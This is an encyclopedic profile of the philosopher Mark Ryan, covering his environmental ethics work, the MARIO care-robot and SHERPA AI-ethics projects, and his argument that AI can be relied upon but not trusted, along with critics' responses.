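# Mark Ryan, philosopher of AI ethics at Wageningen: career, projects and main arguments

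## Who is Mark Ryan, and how did he come to AI ethics?

Mark Ryan is a philosopher who works on the ethics of digital technology, mainly artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and data sharing. He is a digital ethics researcher at Wageningen Economic Research, a Dutch institute that studies farming and food for governments and companies. He previously held research posts in Galway, Twente and Stockholm. In his best-known paper, from 2020, he argues that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust one.

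AI ethics deals with what the people who build, sell and use AI systems owe to everyone those systems affect. Philosophers in the field often work with lawyers, computer scientists and social scientists on publicly funded projects. Ryan entered the field this way, moving from care robots to AI and big data through two large projects funded by Horizon 2020, the European Union's research funding programme for 2014–2020.

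Ryan trained in environmental philosophy. He wrote his doctoral thesis at the National University of Ireland, Galway (now the University of Galway), then worked there as a postdoctoral researcher. His member profile at 4TU.Ethics and Technology, the joint ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities, also lists the University of Twente in the Netherlands and KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and gives Wageningen as his current employer.

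### Precaution and the health of ecosystems

Ryan was writing about precaution before he finished his doctorate. The University of Twente lists his 2013 book chapter, *The precautionary principle, libertarianism and paternalism*, under his full name, Mark Joseph Ryan. The title points to a familiar complaint that a state acting against uncertain harms may end up deciding which risks people are allowed to run.

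The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the science is certain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, part of the case for it is that uncertainty should not excuse inaction. Decision makers who face high stakes and lack important information then need some other rule. How much the principle demands depends on its wording, and the University of Copenhagen's *Precautionary principle* presents the two most influential versions. The version in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992 applies only where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", in which case a lack of full certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement of 1998 has hardly any threshold, since it covers any activity that raises threats of harm to human health or the environment.

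Ecosystem health, the other half of Ryan's thesis, is a metaphor for the condition of an ecosystem. Its advocates like it because politicians and the public immediately understand the word "health". But according to the encyclopedia article *Ecosystem health*, there is no universally accepted benchmark for a healthy ecosystem. Whether an ecosystem counts as healthy depends on the measure used and on what a society wants from the land, and some critics object that the concept is value-laden.

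*The precautionary ecosystem health principle* (Ryan, 2015) combines the precautionary principle with the idea of ecosystem health. Precaution alone gives officials a reason to act early but leaves open what to protect, while ecosystem health gives them something to protect but no guidance for when the evidence is thin. Ryan largely accepts the criticism that "health" is a value-laden word. He calls it a thick descriptor, the philosopher's term for a word that both describes and evaluates, as "brave" and "cruel" do.

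Ryan explains why a healthy ecosystem is worth having through weak anthropocentrism, the view that nature's value comes from human beings but is not limited to what they can consume or sell. He wants this to replace the view, held by many environmental philosophers, that nature has intrinsic value, which it would keep even if no human ever gained from it. Ecosystems give people goods and services, as well as what he calls cultural services, which enrich life in recreational, spiritual and psychological ways. He holds that the worth of these benefits can be estimated without a market price, which matters for benefits such as clean air, since nobody can restrict access to it and charge for it.

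The second term Ryan relies on is contributory value, the worth a thing has through what it adds to a larger whole. Few people admire dung beetles and nobody farms them, but they have value because they help maintain pastures that feed people, so one need not claim that they matter for their own sake. On this view, a species that adds nothing to its ecosystem and that nobody enjoys has no obvious claim to protection, and a defender of intrinsic value will think that reason enough to reject the view. But it gives Ryan a question that a ministry can investigate, namely what an ecosystem does and for whom.

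Ryan departs most sharply from the Rio wording on the threshold for precaution. He argues that catastrophic and irreversible harm should not decide when precaution starts, and that resilience, an ecosystem's capacity to take a disturbance and go on functioning, is the better guide. This seems to follow from his preference for an adaptive, dynamic approach over fixed ecological benchmarks. Change is only "irreversible" relative to a benchmark, a state to which the system can no longer return. Ecosystems change all the time, with or without people, and many of those changes are permanent but harmless. A lake can also lose its ability to recover over thirty years of fertiliser run-off without any event that people would call a catastrophe, so an official who waits for the threat of a catastrophe will fail to protect the lake.

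Resilience is harder to apply than the Rio threshold, though, because regulators still have to decide how much of it an ecosystem may lose before they step in. The Rio threshold is crude, but with it regulators at least don't have to treat every disturbance as an emergency. As part of his answer, Ryan favours a post-normal approach to science, in which the public's view of a risk counts alongside the scientists' view when facts are uncertain and values are in dispute.

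The thesis became a book, *Human Value, Environmental Ethics, and Sustainability*, which Rowman & Littlefield International published in October 2016. It keeps the same principle at its centre and applies it to practical questions, such as how to balance present needs against those of future generations and whether to protect single species or entire ecosystems. Ryan (2016) starts with the history of ecosystem health, then covers the two value theories, followed by a pair of chapters on health as something measurable and health as something valued. The book ends with precaution, with a chapter on what triggers it, how to decide and how to apply the decision. Alan Holland, an emeritus professor at Lancaster University, praised the book for its attention to "the often neglected issue of implementation". His praise is a publisher's endorsement and so weak evidence of quality, but Ryan does return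 to implementation in his later work.

### MARIO

Ryan had been working on robots for a while by the time the book came out. The Galway repository dates his thesis to 20 January 2015. On 1 February 2015, the university began coordinating MARIO ("Managing active and healthy aging with use of caring service robots"). According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, MARIO ran until 31 January 2018 and cost €3,994,857, all funded by the European Union.

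The project set out to address loneliness among people with dementia, many of whom lose the confidence to take part in social life and become isolated. The case for using a robot, according to Engineers Ireland's *Robot MARIO a hit with older people living with dementia*, is that human company is the best remedy but the health services lack the resources to provide it. The team built a companion robot that could approach and follow a person and hold a simple conversation. It had applications for music, games, news, memories, and family photographs and contacts.

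The consortium tried the robot in a hospital in Italy, in residential care in Ireland and in a community setting in the United Kingdom. The final evaluation, described in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, involved 38 people with dementia, 28 relatives and other informal carers, 28 professional carers and 13 managers. People with dementia accepted the robot, enjoyed using it and were content to let it carry out part of the comprehensive geriatric assessment, a broad check of an older patient's condition. The robot took over about half of that procedure and saved roughly 20 of the usual 45 minutes. The consortium reports a clear effect on loneliness, but warns a few lines later that the samples were too small and the evaluation too short for definitive conclusions. The warning deserves more weight, so MARIO established that people would accept and even like such a robot, but not that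 it reduces loneliness.

Ryan worked on the project's ethics. University of Galway's *H2020 MARIO* lists the Galway philosopher Heike Felzmann as ethics lead and Ryan as project researcher. The ethics work consisted of a framework, a set of checklists for the engineers to use during development, and an evaluation of ethical elements of the project. Ryan was one of five co-authors of the framework, *MARIO D1.2. Ethics Framework* (Beyan, Felzmann and colleagues, 2015).

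His first paper on digital technology came out of the same work. *Implementing an ethical approach to big data analytics in assistive robotics* (Felzmann, Ryan and colleagues, 2015) starts from the fact that newer robots gather information, send it elsewhere and draw on information from outside. It then discusses the ethical considerations this raises for particular functions of MARIO in the homes and care institutions of people with mild to moderate dementia.

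The robot's applications made this a practical worry. A robot that helps with a geriatric assessment handles medical information. The team also prototyped a feature for the memories application that detected emotionally charged expressions, so that the robot could adapt to the user's reactions. The Health Research Board's *Bioethics in Big Data*, which summarises a companion study within MARIO, lists questions about what data the robot collects, at which point in the processing privacy is at stake, and who needs access. Consent, the usual safeguard for personal data, is difficult here because it presupposes that people understand what they agreed to and can change their minds. Someone with dementia may manage this on one day and not on another. The companion study therefore set out to design a form of consent adapted to such users and their carers.

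Other members of the team raised a more basic doubt in *Robot-assisted care for elderly with dementia* (Felzmann, Beyan and colleagues, 2015), a conference talk in which Ryan had no part. They asked whether a care robot could give its users any real power over their own care, a question about the technology's social effects as much as about the machine itself.

Neither of Ryan's institutional profiles explains why he changed subjects. The reason may simply be that the university where he had just taken his doctorate was running a four-million-euro project that needed ethicists. The two subjects are also closer than they look. His thesis was about acting early, on incomplete evidence, and taking ordinary people's judgement of risk into account. Ethics checklists for a robot still under construction apply much the same policy. Ryan carried over a way of working, in which the philosopher joins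 while decisions are still open, more than his environmental theory. The published summaries of the robot work mention neither ecosystem health nor a precautionary principle.

For a time he did both. The author's note to the 2016 book describes him as a teaching and research associate in philosophy at Galway, so he was there midway through the MARIO project.

### Twente, Stockholm and Wageningen

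MARIO ended in January 2018. That year Ryan was working on SHERPA, a European project on the ethics of AI and big data, which he joined at the University of Twente. His publication list at 4TU.Ethics and Technology is nearly all environmental philosophy up to 2016, apart from the MARIO papers, and all about digital technology from 2018 on. The 2018 entries begin with a report for SHERPA and a short article in Dutch, written with two co-authors, on how to balance AI, big data and ethics.

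After that he was a postdoctoral researcher in the philosophy department at KTH in Stockholm, according to his Wageningen University & Research staff profile, *dr. MJ (Mark) Ryan*. The profile gives no dates for the post, but it must fall between his time at Twente and his move to Wageningen. It was probably short, because the 4TU list, which stops at 2020, already places him at Wageningen. He published widely in these years, including a 2019 paper on the ethical, legal, social and economic effects that self-driving vehicles might have in 2025, and a 2020 defence of digital contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic, with South Korea as his case.

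Wageningen Economic Research is an unusual place for a philosopher. It grew out of the Agricultural Economic Institute, which farming organisations founded in the late 1930s to collect and analyse data for agricultural policy, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Wageningen Social & Economic Research*. The institute joined Wageningen University & Research in 1998 and became Wageningen Economic Research in 2016. In January 2025 it merged with a sister institute for international development to form Wageningen Social & Economic Research, though the biography on Ryan's staff profile still uses the older name.

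The institute does applied research. AcademicTransfer's recruitment page, *Wageningen University & Research*, presents it as an independent adviser to governments and companies whose methods include policy analysis, consumer research and monitoring. It also has statutory tasks, which outside reviewers assessed alongside its quality, viability and impact in the WCDI and WEcR Review Committee's *Assessment report WCDI and WEcR Wageningen Research 2024* (2024). Its government work includes monitoring, with the national public health institute, how Dutch manure policy affects farm management and water quality.

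A digital ethics researcher at Wageningen studies what happens when digital tools enter the agri-food sector, meaning farming and the processing, trade and supply of food. Ryan first appears there as a postdoc in a section for innovation, risk management and information governance, and his later profile lists him in the Data Science & Innovation unit. He works on AI, robotics and data-sharing, as well as responsible innovation, which means considering a technology's social effects during its development. His specialisations on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, are almost entirely in the ethics of technology. The longer list on his Wageningen profile still includes environmental philosophy and food ethics.

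## What did he do in the SHERPA project with Bernd Stahl?

At the University of Twente, Ryan joined SHERPA, a European project that examined how AI and big data affect ethics and human rights. It ran from 2018 to 2021 under Horizon 2020, and its researchers called the combination of AI and big data analytics "smart information systems". According to CORDIS, the project's 11 partners in six European countries included universities, companies, standards bodies and artists. They planned to study these systems through case studies, scenarios and artworks, ask stakeholders what worried them, and then propose remedies, including terms of reference for a regulator. The project leaflet *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)* names Bernd Stahl, a professor at De Montfort University in Leicester, as coordinator.

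Twente led the case studies, and Ryan worked on them with Kevin Macnish of its philosophy department. Ryan helped design the method for all ten cases, wrote or co-wrote three of them, and was first author of two papers that compared them.

### Ten case studies

The project began with the concern, set out in *Understanding Ethics and Human Rights in Smart Information Systems* (Macnish, Ryan and Stahl, 2018), that policymakers were under pressure to regulate AI but knew little about how organisations used it. The Twente team listed 16 areas of society that use AI systems. It did case studies on ten and left five others, including healthcare and defence, to SHERPA's scenarios, which dealt with technology not yet in wide use. It dropped the last, banking, because it could find nobody to interview.

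Within each area, the choice of organisation depended on the partners' expertise and contacts, and on who would agree to talk. Ryan, Antoniou and colleagues (2021), in *Research and Practice of AI Ethics*, list the results:

| Area | Organisation | Interviewees | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee monitoring | Software company | Two designers | Cyprus |
| Government | City of Amsterdam | Project owner | Netherlands |
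| Agriculture | Multinational | Three managers and specialists | Germany |
| Sustainable development | Four smart city organisations | One from each | Netherlands, Denmark, Germany, Finland |
| Science | Brain research project | Biotechnologist, data scientist, ethicist | United Kingdom |
| Insurance | Health insurance companies | Lawyer, compliance officer | Germany |
| Energy | National energy company | Two industry experts | Netherlands |
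| Communications | Telecoms security department | Four security researchers | Finland |
| Retail | National telecoms company | Head of AI for customer relations | Finland |
| Manufacturing | Supply-chain risk company | Chief executive, marketing officer | Austria |

The interviewers had 24 questions and a checklist of 17 possible ethical issues, and most interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes. The team then labelled passages in the transcripts, starting with issues from the literature and adding new ones as they appeared. The team had hoped to interview several people per organisation but settled for a minimum of one, provided that person knew both the technology and its ethical side.

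Macnish and colleagues acknowledge that authors with little or no background in social science carried out six of the ten case studies. The interviewers hadn't agreed on a style beforehand, so some read out the questions while others let the conversation wander. The authors sent their drafts to the interviewees for checking, but most never replied. When an issue is missing from a case study, it's hard to know whether the organisation didn't have the problem or the interviewer didn't pursue it.

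The study also has a selection problem. The team expected to find some organisations that handled ethical issues well, some that handled them badly, some that looked for issues and found none, and some that never looked. Organisations in the last group have little reason to give ethicists an hour of staff time, so they are less likely to take part.

### Counting crowds in Amsterdam

Ryan's government case is about DrukteRadar ("crowdedness radar"), a project of Amsterdam's technology office. The city had about 850,000 residents and 18 million visitors a year, and officials wanted to predict where crowds would form. *Ethics of Public Use of AI and Big Data* (Ryan, 2019) describes the system some months before its planned launch.

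The team first sought data from city departments, transport operators, phone networks, hotel booking sites, banks and social media. It stored what it got on the city's data platform, estimated how busy each place was, and showed these estimates on a map in green, orange or red. The waste department could use the map to plan cleaning, and the police could use it to spot trouble.

The map had two versions. The district map, for officials, showed people per square metre. The hotspot map, mainly for the public, compared each place with its own usual level at that hour on that day of the week. Dam Square is nearly always packed, so on an ordinary Saturday it might appear only moderately busy. A resident would understand this, but a tourist could easily take it to mean there was plenty of room. The team also had only a few months of data and couldn't yet allow for the seasons. By the time of Ryan's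 interview in November 2018, the team was leaning towards using people per square metre for both maps.

To protect privacy, the project accepted only grouped data covering at least 15 people and reported zero for any place with fewer. Ryan's claim that this makes it impossible to identify individuals is too strong. Grouping makes identification much harder, but anyone who can compare overlapping counts of 40 and 39 people may still learn something about the person missing from the smaller one. The rule also makes quiet places look empty, and these were the places where the city already had the least data of its own.

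Getting the data was difficult. The project employed "data hunters", who asked companies for free data and offered in return a prestigious client and insights they could reuse in other cities. One bank's lawyers refused, and some phone companies wouldn't discuss it. The city let partners keep what they had created but tried to claim any data collected in public space. Ryan recommends that other cities do the same so that they don't depend on a supplier.

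He identifies six issues: access to the system, accuracy of the data, accuracy of the algorithms, data ownership, dependence on suppliers, and privacy and security. Access and ownership had not come up in his review of the literature on government use, and the case studies were meant to find issues like these.

Ryan acknowledges that he spoke to only three people, only one of them in a structured interview, and that the system was not yet in use. He still says the case gives the city an "objective evaluation". This is hard to accept, because nearly everything he reports about the safeguards comes from the project's owner or the city's documents.

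In a second study, *Ethics of Using Smart City AI and Big Data*, Ryan and Gregory (2019) interviewed one person about each of four projects, in Amsterdam, Copenhagen, Hamburg and Helsinki. The interviews show how much can depend on the interviewee. The Copenhagen project was a marketplace where organisations could buy and sell data. The interviewee considered it a purely technical platform with no ethical impacts, although buyers mainly wanted data on people's movements. The Hamburg interviewee was more self-critical, and said it was a weakness that the professionals had started from the technology and only then talked to residents.

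### What the organisations worried about

The 2021 comparison covers all ten cases, with 22 interviews at 13 organisations. Ryan, Macnish and Stahl wrote it with Josephina Antoniou of UCLan Cyprus, Laurence Brooks of De Montfort and Tilimbe Jiya of the University of Northampton. They sorted the issues in the academic literature by how long it would take to address them. They classed privacy and biased data as short-term issues, unemployment and unequal power as medium-term, and machines more intelligent than people as long-term.

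The checklist had grown to 26 issues after a workshop. Only privacy came up in all ten cases, while trust came up in seven and responsibility in five. Interviewees talked more about trust, access to the technology and imbalances of power than the authors had expected from the literature, and less about employment, autonomy and criminal misuse. They hardly mentioned the long-term issues, partly, the authors thought, because organisations like theirs have little influence over them.

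The result for privacy is less informative than it seems, because privacy was on the original checklist and the interviews took place in the year the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, came into force. The low counts for employment, autonomy and misuse are more informative, because these topics were also on the checklist and interviewers had a prompt to raise them.

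The most useful material is about what organisations meant by the words they used. One company in the insurance case sought consent for every new use of its data, but from the insurer that had supplied the data, not the people it described. The employee-monitoring firm confused anonymous data with pseudonymous data, which someone can still trace back to a person with some effort. A city official said that clear policies protected the jobs of staff who worked alongside a chatbot. An insurance interviewee expected AI to reduce the number of people working on fraud cases, but did not say what would happen to them.

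Ryan and colleagues warn that no case represents its whole industry and that the interviewees were not necessarily authorities. In some cases, none of the interviewees had a technical background, and in others, all of them were technologists. Ryan and colleagues say this is normal in social science and not a shortcoming. That is fair if the question is how organisations see their own ethical problems. But they also conclude that organisations are taking measures on issues such as data protection and security, and the evidence for this is mostly what the organisations themselves said.

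*Organisational Responses to the Ethical Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, by Stahl, Antoniou, Ryan, Macnish and Jiya, examines how organisations respond to these problems. CORDIS includes it in the official list of SHERPA publications. The case studies contain several such responses. Amsterdam had arranged for the accountancy firm KPMG to audit its algorithms. The Austrian company, which predicts strikes and protests from social media, would not give any customer exclusive access to its data on unrest unless the purpose was to prevent repression or protect human rights. It also had a commercial reason for this policy, because its public funding required it to take human rights into account.

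### AI and the Sustainable Development Goals

The same six authors had already used part of this material to examine a common argument for AI, that it will help the world meet the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. In *The Ethical Balance of Using Smart Information Systems*, Ryan, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) searched six of the cases, with 13 interviews at nine organisations, for links to the goals. They found links to six goals, including those on hunger, health, clean energy and cities.

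In case after case, the system that served a goal also created a problem. Smart electricity grids make it easier to use renewable energy, but every connected device gives an attacker another way in, and one failure can set off others. Employee-tracking software reduces fraud and paperwork, which may help economic growth. But the same goal also calls for decent work, which an employer can undermine by misusing the software against staff. The authors conclude that a system's contribution to a goal doesn't settle whether its use is acceptable.

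The evidence supports that caution, but it can't show whether the benefits outweigh the worries, because the worries come from the interviews and the benefits come largely from other research and from what the organisations hoped to achieve.

### Ninety-one sets of guidelines

In *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* (2021), Ryan and Stahl analysed 91 sets of guidelines, 82 from an earlier survey and nine that they added. The earlier survey had grouped guidelines by principle, but an engineer who knows that fairness matters may still not know how to act on it. Ryan and Stahl therefore collected the guidelines' specific instructions under 11 principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, privacy, beneficence (doing good), freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity, and solidarity.

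Under the guidelines, developers should keep a record of where data came from and how they were cleaned, look for unfair bias at every stage, and build security into a system's design. Organisations that use AI should decide who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. They should tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and let them challenge decisions that harm them. If a system causes harm, the developer is usually responsible for faults in its design, and the organisation using it for faults in how it applied the system. One of the more drastic instructions is to shut down any system that is no longer under human control.

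Ryan and Stahl don't endorse all this advice, and they leave it to others to check whether it is justified or even consistent. They expect conflicts, for example between privacy and transparency. Their list also contains a conflict over personal data, since a developer who tests for ethnic bias may need to know people's ethnicity, but the guidelines say to collect as little personal data as possible. Ryan and Stahl also admit that telling people to do something is little help if they don't know how. They doubt that guidelines will have much effect while they remain "long, wordy and difficult to digest", though their own instructions run to ten pages and have the same problem.

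Ryan, the philosopher Björn Lundgren and colleagues also produced two sets of guidelines for SHERPA, one for developing AI and big data systems and another for using them. Ryan wrote the first draft in July 2019, and Lundgren wrote most of the later ones.

### A self-driving commute in 2025

Ryan's best-known forecast from these years, about self-driving vehicles, also came out of SHERPA. *The Future of Transportation* (Ryan, 2019) presents it as one of the project's scenarios, each about a technology's effects in 2025. He chose what SHERPA called a policy scenario, a single plausible account of the near future, because he thought a set of best and worst cases would give policymakers contradictory futures and no clear idea of what to do. Twenty experts discussed the topic at a one-day workshop. The draft then went back to them, then to more than 30 other experts, and finally to more than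 100 members of the public.

The scenario follows Hans Adrian, a 38-year-old software developer who owns a self-driving Waymo and works on his laptop during his commute in Munich. The car drives itself in approved parts of the city, but he has to take over in most other places. He took 12 lessons and passed a test before he was allowed to use it. Only seven cities in the world have fully integrated such cars.

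Ryan was right that where driverless cars were allowed would vary from place to place. In 2026 Waymo still offers driverless rides only in certain cities. The scenario was less accurate about ownership, since Hans has his own car and Waymo runs a taxi service. Ryan did foresee ride-sharing, but mainly as a way to reduce costs.

The scenario's least accurate prediction is that self-driving cars will still have more accidents per mile than cars with human drivers. Ryan supports this with figures from 2017, when self-driving cars had an accident every 48,000 miles and ordinary cars had one every 2.08 million miles. But Waymo's own published safety data show fewer injury crashes for its driverless cars than for comparable human drivers. The policymakers in Ryan's scenario had decided not to wait for cars that were 75 to 95% safer than people, because they thought it would take too long.

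## Why does he reject the terms "trustworthy AI" and "human-centred AI"?

By 2019 both terms were prominent in European AI policy. That April, an independent expert group set up by the European Commission published its guidelines for "trustworthy AI" (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), which presents the guidelines, is subtitled "Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence".

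Ryan thinks both terms are misleading. "Trustworthy AI" implies that a machine can be trustworthy, which he thinks is impossible, and "human-centred AI" relies on an idea of the human that he doesn't think anyone can define.

### Five components of trust

In its guidelines, the expert group wanted trustworthiness from the designers and organisations behind AI, from the wider system of people and technology around it, and from the technology itself. Ryan, who wrote *In AI We Trust* (2020) at KTH, rejects only the claim about the technology itself.

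Ryan analyses trust as a relation in which A trusts B to do X. A is confident that B will do it, believes B is competent, and is vulnerable to what B does. B could also betray A, and A has some view of B's motives. Philosophers disagree about betrayal and motive, and he sorts their views into three accounts. On the rational account, trust is a prediction that B will do X, whatever B's reasons. On the affective account, A expects B to act out of goodwill. On the normative account, A expects B to do X because B ought to, given their relationship.

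| Component | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Competence | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Vulnerability | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Possible betrayal | Not required | Required | Required | No |
| Motive | Irrelevant | Goodwill | Commitment to A | No |

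Confidence in AI is often low. Ryan cites a survey in which half of 1,000 Americans said they feared it, but notes that people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. He treats competence as mostly an engineering problem, since chess programs that were inadequate in the early 1990s later became excellent. It is easy to show that people are vulnerable to AI. A self-driving car can injure its passenger, a bank's system can cost a customer money, and even people who never chose to use AI are exposed to it.

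One reason Ryan thinks AI can't be trusted is that it can't betray us. He holds that it is right to feel betrayed when someone we trust lets us down, and disappointed when something we rely on does. When a lift breaks down or a dog tears up the couch, people may be disappointed, but they don't normally feel betrayed. Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines ordering a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot to drive through a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital. The robot refuses. Tavani feels let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no choice. The concession is useful to Ryan because Tavani argues in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics* that people and machines can have trust relationships.

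Ryan also argues that AI has the wrong motives for trust, or none. On the affective account, the trustee must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. A friend should keep a secret because he cares, not because he'd get into trouble for telling it. An AI system can copy this behaviour, but Ryan thinks it can't care, because its decisions don't matter to it. The normative account requires a trustee who understands the expectation, can break it for a good moral reason, and can fairly be blamed. For example, someone trusted with a friend's secret should go to the police if the secret is that the friend has a politician locked in his basement. Ryan argues that AI can't bear moral responsibility for such a choice.

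AI meets every requirement of the rational account of trust, so Ryan has to explain why relying on it isn't trust. He uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If the women know this, they can rely on him and may be disappointed if he changes, but he can't betray them, because they never trusted him. According to the rational account, they could trust him because his record is good, so Ryan concludes that the account describes reliance rather than trust. He also draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that competent people with the same evidence should agree about who is reliable but needn't agree about whom to trust. The parties to a peace treaty may have to trust people with a bad record.

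Ryan's whole conclusion depends on this step, because AI satisfies one of the three accounts of trust he began with. The example is less decisive than he thinks. A defender of the rational account can say that the employer's motive is also evidence, since fear is a poor guarantee of good behaviour and the women have reason to predict worse once he thinks he can get away with it. On Russell Hardin's version of the account, which Ferrario (2025) describes in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, trust rests on a belief about how the two parties' interests are related.

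The example works better if the sanctions are certain and permanent, because the women could then rely completely on their employer, yet most people would still hesitate to call that trust. But the employer has a bad motive and a machine may have no motive at all, so the examples of the lift and the dog are still needed to cover that case.

### Companies and networks

Ryan also worries that calling an AI trustworthy reduces its makers' responsibility, because it treats the AI as something that could answer for its actions. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car's AI was at fault. He accepts that liability may make companies more cautious, and thinks they should be.

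He is right about the carmaker, but he has no evidence that the word "trustworthy" moves blame from a company to its product. The guidelines he criticises call for mechanisms to ensure responsibility and accountability, and he quotes that passage himself. A company can advertise a trustworthy car and still be liable for it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called the term conceptual nonsense. He also complained that companies had been heavily involved in the guidelines and would use them for ethics washing (looking ethical without changing much). Metzinger's complaint is a reason to distrust the label, but it doesn't show that the label shifts blame.

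Jeff Buechner and Tavani had argued that because we often trust whole groups or places without thinking about each member, we might also trust a network of people and machines. One of their examples is an eBay auction. Ryan answers that users rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company, or the people who work there, to deal with fraud. Another example is an airline with poor service, where passengers may resent the airline without resenting any particular employee. Ryan uses this example to argue against them that if trust in a network is trust in the whole, it doesn't extend to each part, and so it doesn't extend to the AI.

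This is a good reply, but it creates a problem elsewhere in Ryan's argument, because an airline doesn't feel anything either. If trust requires feeling, then trusting an airline can only mean trusting its staff, but the example is about trusting the airline itself. If trust doesn't require feeling, then AI's lack of feeling can't rule out trusting it. Ryan mentions both views of organisations and doesn't choose between them. The normative account gives him a way to avoid this problem, because a company can take on obligations, pay compensation and change how it operates. His case is stronger when he bases it on responsibility than on emotion.

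He proposes replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or just "AI", and asking the organisations that use AI, and the people in them, to be trustworthy.

### Do people already trust machines?

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, accepts that machines don't meet the usual criteria for trust. But he argues that a robot can appear to us as a sort of social other, and that this may be enough for "quasi-trust", which depends on how the machine appears to the person and not on what it can do. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. People can trust a swindler, but that doesn't make the swindler trustworthy. Ryan thinks quasi-trust may mislead people about what AI can do and help companies obscure their responsibility.

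Coeckelbergh and Ryan are partly answering different questions. Coeckelbergh asks how people come to relate to robots, while Ryan asks whether robots deserve trust. Psychologists have evidence on the first question. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI", but not "I trust the moon". They grant that trust in AI may be a conceptual mistake, but argue that researchers still need the concept to understand what people do. Ryan can accept all of this, and his warning about misplaced trust matters more if people readily treat AI as a social being.

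Simion and Kelp (2023), two philosophers in Glasgow, challenge Ryan more directly in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they consider goodwill too human a requirement for machines. They argue that an AI system's obligations come from its functions. Suppose a cancer-detecting system can't recognise simple tumours because its designers left them out. It works as designed, but it still ought to recognise them, because detecting tumours is the reason such systems continue to exist. They name Ryan as holding the opposite view, that no proper account of trust applies to AI.

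Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, also appeal to ordinary speech. People say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's old wreck. Anyone who says people cannot trust a car has to explain why so many speakers are wrong. Ryan can point to people's habit of describing machines in human terms, which he discusses at the start of his paper. He can also say that the driver relies on one car and not on the other, which preserves everything the driver wanted to say.

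Kelp and Simion's point about betrayal is harder for Ryan to answer. They take a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, about a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may predict that he'll bring them tomorrow, but he has no duty to, so you can't feel betrayed if he doesn't. Kelp and Simion infer that betrayal requires an expectation about what someone should do, and there are things that an AI system should do. But this kind of "should" applies to anything with a function. A heart should pump blood, to use their own example, but a failing heart doesn't wrong its owner. Betrayal seems to require an obligation to somebody, and having a function doesn't create one.

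Other critics challenged them with the example of YouTube's recommender system, which could be perfect at its job of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, though not at preventing conspiracy theories. That sounds like reliability, which seems to support Ryan's preference for that word. They also argue that AI now diagnoses some cancers much better than doctors, so we need an account that lets people trust it. This is a good reason to want patients to accept the diagnoses, but a hospital could also persuade them with evidence of how often the system is right.

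### Recent assessments

In *Beyond the algorithm*, Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) consider Ryan's view popular in applied philosophy of technology and agree that it fits our inclination to think of trust as something between people. They object that it makes justified trust in AI unattainable, which is a problem in medicine, finance and education. Ryan can reply that a patient trusts the doctor and the hospital but relies on the software.

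Fei Song and colleagues propose a solution close to Ryan's. Song had already argued, in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), that trustworthy AI needs reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Song and colleagues now divide this network into technology, developers, professionals, and social and legal systems, and set a minimum standard for each. Ryan would not call the result trustworthy AI, but he could accept most of it. The minimum standards improve on his proposal, because he says little about how to tell whether an organisation is trustworthy.

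Another option is to keep the word "trust" and change the concept. In *Keep Trusting*, Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues treat trust in AI as distinct from trust between people, although the two have a common core. Ferrario writes that using trust between people as the model for AI, as arguments like Ryan's do, is a choice that needs justification, particularly since philosophers disagree about what trust between people is. He starts from reliance and treats trust as a measure of it. Roughly, we trust a system more if we can rely on it successfully with less monitoring. He agrees with Ryan that reliance is the basic relation, but sees no need to give up the word "trust". His account is the best of the alternatives for measuring trust, but it leaves out betrayal and blame, which are why Ryan cares about the word.

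### From narrow AI to general-purpose models

Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. The expert group had the same focus, and he considered general AI, with human-like abilities across tasks, still speculative. The limit was reasonable in 2020, but someone can now use a single model to write software, discuss a diagnosis and find comfort, so it leaves out much of what people now call AI.

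His argument about companies doesn't depend on the limit. A developer should answer for a general-purpose model just as a carmaker should for a car. However, Ryan supports his claim that AI has no feelings by saying that a machine's emotional responses are pre-defined and programmed, which is a poor description of a language model that learns from huge amounts of text. The claim may still be true, but it now needs an argument about consciousness that he doesn't give. The Johnny-Bot example has the same problem, because Johnny-Bot's innocence depends on specific code that left it no alternative.

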